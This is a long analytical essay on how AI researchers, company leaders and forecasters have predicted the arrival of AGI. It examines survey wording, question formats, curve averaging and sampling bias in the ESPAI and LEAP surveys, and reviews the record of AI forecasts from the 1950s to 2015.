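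Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies the risks of AI, told Fortune (2025) that Altman and Amodei might be "quite optimistic" about when AGI will arrive. He did not think this was a reason to ignore them, saying that governments would make some plans if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030.

### Company staff

Much less is known about what ordinary researchers and engineers at these companies believe. The public evidence is mostly interviews, individual statements and small surveys on other topics.

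Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted the best of the interviews, reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they spoke to 25 people, including seven employees of leading AI companies, four former employees and nine academics. They asked whether the interviewees could see a clear path to AI that does AI research, but did not collect dates for AGI.

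Most of the current company researchers thought steady improvements would be enough. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with an idea that changes the direction of a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognize such ideas in advance. The former company researchers had mixed views.

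The division had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher expected the change to be gradual. Another mentioned colleagues who were not "believers in AGI" but still discussed these scenarios at work. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

These interviews are useful for understanding how people reason but unreliable for estimating how many agree. Field and his co-authors invited 182 people and interviewed 25. Ten of them came through personal recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training program in AI safety. The seven company researchers interviewed are too few to represent the thousands who work at these firms.

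Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that follow-up questions would lower these numbers, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. Anthropic also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, but about how they use its models.

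In its safety assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic reached this conclusion despite having strong commercial reasons to boast about its progress. Staff who expect AGI by 2030 can still accept it, because their forecast assumes several more years of improvement.

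METR is an outside organization that tests models for the leading AI companies. In an informal poll of its staff, more than half gave a median estimate before the end of 2030 for when AI could automate 95% of the fully remote jobs of 2023. The person who reported the result warned that the method was not very robust. Remote work is also easier to automate than the whole economy.

### The groups compared

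| Group | Date | What they were forecasting | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI authors (ESPAI) | Late 2023 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Published AI authors (ESPAI) | Late 2023 | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
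| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can do more than 90% of jobs, better and more cheaply | 2033 |
| AI company leaders | 2023–2025 | Human-level AI or beyond, with varying definitions | No median; statements point to dates from 2026 to about 2035 |

Different definitions explain some of these differences, but probably not the 17-year gap between the safety leaders and the LEAP experts. LEAP's definition is less demanding about physical work and cost, but stricter in other ways because it covers every non-physical occupation and compares AI with top professionals. Attendees who mentioned the effect of physical work said that excluding it would have made their dates even earlier.

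One explanation for the gap is that people close to the leading companies know more. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Employees could see this happening before the company published it. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that insiders also remember the arguments that progress would stall, and saw them turn out to be false. Recent forecasting results give this explanation some support. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while AI experts in general expected too little progress.

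The other explanation is that people join the companies because they already believe AGI is near. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for the leading companies. Legg was giving a date around 2028 more than a decade before ChatGPT, so he cannot have based it on today's models. Safety researchers outside the companies cannot see most unreleased models, yet they expect AGI nearly as early as the company leaders do.

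Both explanations can be true. Separating them would require asking the same researchers for their predicted AGI dates before they join a company, while they work there and after they leave. Their dates should move earlier after they join if inside knowledge matters most, but should already be early before then if selection matters most. There were only four former employees, so their mixed views are at most weak evidence for selection through doubters leaving.

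Academics face pressure too. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described skepticism as part of academic culture. Some of the gap may therefore come from academics understating how soon they expect AGI.

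## How question wording, sampling and averaging change the results

The way a question is worded can change the date a survey reports by decades. In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts randomly split researchers into two groups and asked them nearly the same question in two different ways. The two groups' dates were 69 years apart. Because the split was random, the gap can't be due to different kinds of people answering.

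### Tasks and occupations

Researchers asked about HLMI, which covers every task, gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Those asked about FAOL, which covers every occupation, gave it a 50% chance by 2116. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it, but the two sets of questions differed in three ways that could contribute to it.

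The obvious difference is that the HLMI question asks about tasks and the other asks about occupations. HLMI covers every task, including deciding what needs doing and noticing when it has gone wrong. But researchers may think of that work as part of a job rather than as a task. They could then sincerely expect machines to master every familiar task long before machines can replace a whole profession. If respondents left such work out, 2047 is too early for HLMI as AI Impacts defined it.

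The lead-in also differed. In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the HLMI group gets a definition and then the question. The FAOL group first estimates when four occupations will be automated, then does the same for one they think will be among the last. When they reach FAOL, they have a hard case in mind and can't give an earlier date than they gave for that occupation without contradicting themselves. If the lead-in explains the gap, the HLMI group would have given later dates after the same exercise. The FAOL date could then be the more considered one, or thinking about the hardest job could make people give dates that are too late.

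The lead-in probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Before the FAOL group reached the question about the last occupation, it had already given dates for surgeons and AI researchers that were later than the other group's date for HLMI, even though machines that can do every task can do everything a surgeon does. Respondents also don't seem to take "every task" literally, since as a group they expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics about three years after HLMI.

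Finally, AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This can explain little of the gap. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. For disruption alone to lower the chance from 30% to 2%, respondents would have to think it about 93% likely that a major disruption will hold AI back.

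Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how far it had come towards human-level performance in that time. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL, but it supports the earlier date only weakly, because AI could reach human level in half of these areas and still be far from it in the rest.

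Readers seldom see both dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of them. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date.

### Naming a year or giving a probability

AI Impacts also asks half of respondents to name years for given probabilities (the fixed-probabilities format) and the other half to give probabilities for given years (the fixed-years format). The fixed-years questions cover up to 40 years ahead for HLMI but 50 for FAOL, because of a mistake in an earlier survey.

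The gap between the two formats for HLMI in 2023, 17 years against 34, was not a one-off, since the fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The effect is just as clear in the raw answers, before any averaging of curves. These are the medians that Adamczewski reports for 2023:

| | Respondents who named years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
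| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The median researcher asked to name years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) expected a 50% chance of it by 2043, while the median researcher asked to give probabilities for full automation of labor (FAOL) expected only a 10% chance of it by 2073. The survey assigned these questions at random.

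The question format also affects forecasts for ordinary jobs. When respondents gave probabilities for the automation of retail sales work, the median answer was 50% by 2043. Among those who instead named the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% gave a year before 2043.

One possible reason is that asking people for the year by which an event has a 90% chance of happening leads them to assume that it will happen. They can answer "never", which the analysts record as 100 million years, but the question doesn't encourage it. Someone asked for three probabilities instead can easily enter zero for each.

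A Forecasting Research Institute study of extinction risk found an even larger effect. Members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Others saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found an effect of this size and that AI researchers are more used to numbers. It also points out that respondents who have thought a lot about advanced AI, and have probably met other small probabilities in doing so, don't give lower estimates. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about small probabilities in any survey, including a 5% or 10% chance of HLMI within ten years.

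### From three answers to one date

No respondent has to have given the date 2047. The analysts calculate it in four steps:

1. Each respondent gives three points, such as 10% in 5 years, 50% in 10 years and 90% in 18 years.
2. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to the points. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero and rises towards 100%, with a shape that depends on two numbers.
3. For every future year, they average the probabilities on all the respondents' curves.
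4. The group's date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

In the second step, they choose the curve that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}(p_i - \hat{p}_i)^2$$

where *p* is the probability in the respondent's answer and *p̂* is the probability on the curve at the same date. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly, but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that some curves matched two of a respondent's points and ignored the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, for example, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor, but when he replaced them with curves that passed through every point, the group forecast hardly changed.

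The third step matters much more. Suppose there are only two respondents. A gives 10% in 5 years, 50% in 10 and 90% in 18. B gives 10% in about 32 years, 50% in 100 and 90% in about 232. Gamma curves fit both sets of answers well, and they give these probabilities:

| Years from now | A | B | Mean of the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1% | 26% |
| 21 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 21% | 60% |
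| 100 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 75% |

The mean of the two respondents' curves reaches 50% in 21 years, while the median of their individual 50% dates (the midpoint, for two people) is 55 years. The mean curve gets there so much earlier because A is almost certain of the event by year 21, so the average reaches 50% even though B gives the event a very low probability by then. If B doubled all three dates, the mean curve would reach 50% in 25 years, but the median date would rise to 105 years.

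If a third respondent agrees with B, the median respondent expects a 50% chance in 100 years, but the mean of the curves reaches 50% in about 57 years. Averaging the curves can therefore give a date decades earlier than the one most of the group would give.

The mean takes account of how sure each person is, while the median prevents a few people from having much influence. Some statisticians prefer a third method, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the third method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the third method's result falls to 1%. Adamczewski could not use this method on the ESPAI answers because a single 0% or 100% decides the result, and many respondents gave one or the other.

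### What Adamczewski's reanalysis changed

Adamczewski made four changes to the way AI Impacts had presented the 2023 answers. He used curves that pass through all three points, pooled them by the median, combined the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, and showed how widely individual forecasts varied. His results differ a lot from the earlier ones:

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
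|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for FAOL comes from his table and is slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The 2073 date is later than 2047 partly because half of the weight now goes to people who answered a question that produces much later dates, so it is not a correction of the earlier date. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement. He had very low confidence in the switch to medians, which he made mainly because the median gives the same result whether one pools years or probabilities.

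The median also makes the group look more certain, even though the respondents themselves are no more certain than before. In his combined forecast, the chance rises from 20% to 80% over only 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI and almost 800 for FAOL under the original method. A median isn't affected by how far away the outlying answers are, so people who give a high chance very early or a low chance very late no longer stretch the curve.

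He was most confident that he had shown the range of opinion. A quarter of researchers put the chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. Some of this spread comes from question wording, because he combined answers to different versions of the question. He notes that one could describe researchers' opinions as unstable instead of saying that they disagree.

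### A vote share reported as a probability

For LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match. It first reported the average answers, 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", as the chance that each scenario would happen, although the question hadn't asked for that.

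Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate's chance of winning is 90%.

An answer of 23% could reflect very different beliefs. Suppose a panelist puts the chance of rapid progress at 15%, and thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 11% would choose it if it didn't. On average, this panelist should expect about 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.11). A second panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would give the same answer. A third might have the same beliefs as the first but report the most likely share, 11%, instead of the average. One panelist admitted in the discussion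 of Bouchard's post that he had misunderstood the question.

The institute accepted this criticism. By early December 2025 it had changed the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Bouchard also argued that even the slow scenario was close to AGI, and that presenting it as the minimum would lead panelists to expect more progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. AI in the slow scenario also rarely solves difficult problems in new ways. Todd reported that AI had solved hundreds of important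 open problems in mathematics by October 2026, which suggests that the scenario did not set the minimum too high, at least for research.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, doubted that the wording had much effect. He argued that panelists would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had seen it as a very high minimum. Bouchard answered that nobody can measure a framing effect from one version of a question. This is a good point, because anyone who saw only the HLMI answers in ESPAI would have no reason to suspect that asking about occupations would add 69 years.

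The report's author also defended asking about the panel's future vote. A description as broad as "rapid progress" has no objective test, so people could still disagree in 2030 about whether it had happened. A vote can be counted, which allows the institute to reward accurate forecasters. The drawback is that the answers no longer directly show what panelists believe. To learn that, the institute could also ask each panelist for the probability of each scenario, though it couldn't score those answers.

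### Who answers and who does not

Sampling could also shift the results. In 2023, AI Impacts reached 18,459 researchers by email and 15% responded, compared with 4% for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. A trial had shown that offering $50 raised the response rate substantially, so AI Impacts offered it to everyone.

A higher response rate leaves less room for bias but does not rule it out. Suppose a quarter of respondents expect HLMI within ten years. If researchers who expect this were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share among the researchers would be 14%. If they were half as likely, it would be 40%. Nobody has measured how much this belief affects response, so the true share remains very uncertain even with thousands of respondents.

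Grace and colleagues checked what they could. They looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, and found that some groups were underrepresented:

| Group | Participation |
|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee |
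| Researchers from Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee |

Underrepresenting a group changes the result only if its members hold different views. Neither citation count nor years in the field had a significant effect on HLMI dates. People who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others did. They made up about 39% of those who gave an HLMI date and a region, and correcting for their lower response rate would raise this to about 46%. That would make the average date less than a year earlier.

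The effect of low participation by industry researchers is harder to assess. Grace and colleagues found that most of the characteristics they checked had no significant link to predicted HLMI dates. But "industry" includes many companies that are not trying to build AGI, so this comparison can't show whether staff at the leading laboratories were missing or what they would have said.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers explained why they distrusted the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the people who do reply get less email or are more eager to be heard, and so tend to be more junior. Senior researchers were less likely to reply, but the citation figures suggest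 that this had little effect on the forecast dates. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts leaves out the main AI ethics conferences, and correcting for response rates can't account for people who were never invited.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them reflected a preoccupation with existential risk, and he objected to being asked to assume that HLMI will be built. People who refuse for such reasons may well expect HLMI later than those who take part. His objection to the assumption, however, applies to the questions about the effects of HLMI, since respondents who are asked for a date can answer "never" or 0%. In the 2022 questionnaire, the question about dates also comes first, before any mention of extinction, so the later questions cannot have influenced the answer.

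Katja Grace replied for AI Impacts that few people could have refused the survey because of its content. The invitation did not mention risk, and only about 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. Nearly everyone who started reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even the question skipped most often, about when AI researchers could be automated, got an answer from 90%.

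This is good evidence that people did not leave in protest halfway through, but it is weaker evidence about the 15,000 or so who never opened the survey. In 2024, AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined to take part could explain why. Only 12 replied, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that reason is.

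Grace also argues that the survey did not mainly attract people devoted to the subject. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% had given that much thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. These figures make it unlikely that committed believers dominated the sample, but they also mean that most of the forecasts came from people who had not studied the question closely. Respondents spent about a quarter of an hour on the entire survey.

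Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave a median estimate of 9% for the risk of extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. This could mean that thinking about the risk makes people take it more seriously, or that worried people think about it more. One table in the paper suggests a much larger difference, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That table can't be right as it stands, because another table gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome. Neither table covers HLMI dates, so it is unclear whether people who think more about AGI expect it sooner.

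A commenter on the post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying them more, perhaps $100 each. The roughly $139,000 that AI Impacts offered its respondents would then cover a 35% response rate. The sample would be half the size, but the group averages would still be precise enough, and the risk of bias, which is the bigger problem, would be much lower. Grace partly agrees. She lists non-response among the survey's main weaknesses and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ.

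### Which findings hold up

The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is one of the safer findings, because AI Impacts asked the same questions in both years. When Grace and colleagues compared only respondents who had named years, the typical wait was about 12 years shorter in 2023 for HLMI and about 38 years shorter for FAOL. Even the question format that produced later HLMI forecasts in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. Researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, although the size of the change is less certain.

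Respondents also disagreed widely when they answered the same question. Asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% gave answers from 4% to 75%, a range that differences in wording or curve fitting cannot explain.

In both question formats, a sizeable minority of researchers expect HLMI within ten years. At least 15% of those who gave probabilities put the chance at 50% or more, and at least 15% of those who named years expected even odds within about seven years. Fewer than 15% in either format gave FAOL at least even odds within ten years. Any claim about how many AI researchers expect AGI soon therefore has to specify which question they answered.

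The surveys don't support a single year as "the date when experts expect AGI". Comparisons between groups are also less reliable when the groups answered in different formats. The AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 named years, and their median was 2033, 14 years earlier than ESPAI's combined date of 2047. But the ESPAI respondents who also named years gave a 50% chance by 2040, only seven years after the safety leaders' median. The real difference in belief may be even smaller, because the safety leaders answered more than two years later and were given a definition that is easier to meet.

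## The record of AI forecasts from the 1950s to 2015

AI researchers have been forecasting human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. Several founders of the field expected such machines within a few decades and were badly wrong. People often cite these failures to dismiss anyone who expects AGI soon. Whether that is fair depends on what the founders actually predicted and how many of their colleagues agreed.

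Muehlhauser read many of the original texts for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate some of the best-known predictions.

### What the founders predicted

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion and write music that critics value | 1967 |
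| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines will design better machines, causing an explosion in science | 1978 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" is more likely than not | By 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | 1990s |

Simon made the chess prediction in a talk he published with Allen Newell in 1958. He thought machines could already think, learn and create, and that the remaining task was to widen the range of problems they could handle until it matched the human mind's. He didn't say when that would happen. Many early researchers thought that mastering chess would bring machines most of the way to matching the human mind, because they expected the principles behind great chess to underlie all intelligent behavior. A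 computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, but the program could only play chess.

Writers often date Simon's "any work" prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage even when machines are better at every job, as long as the machines' lead is smaller in some jobs than in others. Simon's sentence is therefore still a forecast that machines would be capable of all human work by 1980.

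Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, came closest to giving a proper forecast. In 1959 he thought a useful artificial brain would probably be built within a century, and guessed that if so, it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years. By 1962 he had settled on 1978. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected that a machine equal to a human baby would then need far more money, and that people could educate it and ask it to design its own successor. He put the cost at between about $50 million and $5 billion. In 1970 he moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years, which lengthened his expected wait from 16 years to 24.

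Minsky wrote in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. He seems to have thought that researchers mainly lacked the right programs. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said that the IBM 704 could still possibly match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704.

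These forecasts of general intelligence all gave dates more than ten years away, so none was a near-term AGI belief. The founders' famous mistaken forecasts covered periods of roughly 15 to 35 years. John McCarthy, who named the field, may be an exception. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, but this is a secondhand account written 25 years later.

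### The quotation in *Life*

The most extreme early prediction may be a fabrication. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Darrach added that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and that many asked for 15 years instead.

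Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also described watching Shakey hurry from office to office, but the team was changing computers then and had not demonstrated anything to him. He claimed that Shakey could explore the Moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. He also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

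Minsky's own account isn't fully reliable either. He recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, or of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977. Minsky also predicted in 1967 that AI would be largely solved within a generation, so he was an optimist whether or not he gave Darrach those dates.

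### What other researchers expected

Famous predictions are a poor guide to what researchers across a field believe, because those who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. According to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how long human-level AI would take.

The best evidence is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, published the results in *Nature*. Respondents estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at adult human level. Muehlhauser gives these shares, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding:

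| Expected wait | Date implied | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The largest group, 41%, correctly expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years, while the other 59% expected it sooner.

Hardly any of these researchers seem to have expected AGI soon. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts five answer options, and Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, describes a scale from five to 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes respondents as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. If that is right, very few chose five or ten years.

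Because respondents had so few options, the median is uncertain. Grace puts it at 50 years but notes that people who would have said 35 may have rounded up. If the middle group's real estimates were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median was about 42 years, or 2014.

The poll is also weak because respondents apparently gave no probabilities and little is known about how they were chosen. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) describes the answers as samples of subjective opinion and says that no objective basis for such forecasts existed. The poll also took place 16 years after the field's founding workshop, when some early enthusiasm may have worn off. No poll of researchers from 1960 is known, and the next expert survey Muehlhauser found is from 2005.

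Even so, the 1972 poll is strong evidence that AI researchers have not always been as optimistic as they are now. In that poll, 27% of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years. In the 2023 ESPAI, about half of the researchers who named years gave HLMI at least even odds of arriving within 20 years, even though HLMI is a harder standard than the 1972 poll's.

Other documents from the time were also cautious. *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memorandum from McCarthy's files at Stanford, said that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a program likely to produce it by a given time. The same year, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, by Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, described machines as "still remote" from human-level intelligence.

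The collapse of the early 1980s AI boom is weak evidence about forecasts of AGI, because the boom was mostly about expert systems. These programs imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task, such as configuring orders for computers. In a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three from between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn colleagues that excessive expectations could end in disaster.

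### The skeptics

Some early critics understood the difficulties better than the optimists did. In 1960, the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that computers could not produce fully automatic, high-quality translation because translators rely on knowledge of the world. His example was "The box was in the pen", where a reader knows that the pen must be an enclosure because boxes don't fit inside writing pens. In 1966, a US advisory committee found no prospect of machines soon translating general scientific text, and the government stopped funding the work. By 1973, even Michie, an AI enthusiast, accepted that a translation program would need to know as much about the world as the writers it translated.

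The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI more broadly in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak, but concluded that Dreyfus was largely correct about the AI methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Few AI researchers responded to it, and those who did often misrepresented it. Dreyfus also wrote loosely, calling things impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. His argument left open what other methods might achieve.

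The British mathematician James Lighthill had the most effect on funding. Powell writes that Lighthill's review for the Science Research Council, submitted in 1972 and published the next year, recommended moving money from building robots to industrial and biomedical uses. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) includes comments by other scientists, among them Michie, whose work Lighthill had criticized.

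Some leading engineers were doubtful too. At the 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that computers would soon do much more. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth workshop and was more sympathetic to AI than Pierce, but he wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

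Skeptics could also judge badly. In a 1961 book against AI, the librarian Mortimer Taube appeared to argue that machine learning was impossible, while admitting that programs had already learned to play checkers. Most of the skeptics gave no dates, so nobody can score them as forecasters.

Muehlhauser tried to judge what a careful outsider could have concluded at the time. He thinks he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He made this guess in hindsight and says he can't be sure of it.

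### Collections of past predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a set of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had found the predictions by searching the literature.

Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions about superintelligence or partial AI. He had to use his judgment for phrases such as "within thirty years", which could describe a range or an end date.

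The resulting dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala suggested that experts and non-experts might be guessing in a similar way, and concluded that experts added nothing.

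That conclusion rested on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the dataset did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how people reached their predictions, and its "expert authority" category covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this category as a list of experts, and they agreed that this was an error. Their expert group included Darrach, the *Life* journalist, and five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had entries in both the expert and non-expert groups.

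Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People working specifically on AGI predicted much earlier dates than other AI researchers did, although some of the groups compared are very small. Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others", but only about one in four predictions by AI researchers outside AGI fell in that range.

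AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a more thorough revision. AI Impacts removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that were not about general AI, and survey results that the original dataset had counted as single predictions. The survey results included the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, which Grace found had apparently been entered twice. After AI Impacts added a few predictions, the dataset had 65.

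AI Impacts also dated people's statements differently, recording the year after which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. Under Armstrong's method, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could give dates fifty years apart, though speakers probably mean much the same by both. The median date was 2037 under AI Impacts' method and 2030 under Armstrong's.

The revised data give mixed support to the idea that AI is always predicted to be the same number of years away. Forecasters expected similar waits before 2000 and afterward. If they had settled on a fixed date, the waits should have shortened as it approached. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so there was little time for a change to show.

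The earliest forecasters were unusually optimistic. In all six predictions from before 1980, the predicted wait was shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

People who make public predictions also tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer a survey. AI Impacts compared several surveys with public statements by similar groups and found a gap of roughly a decade, although the categories were rough and about half of the comparisons showed little difference. Still, a researcher who thinks AI is imminent has more reason to announce it than one who thinks it is a century away, so collections of public predictions probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

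### Whether people expect AGI just in time for themselves

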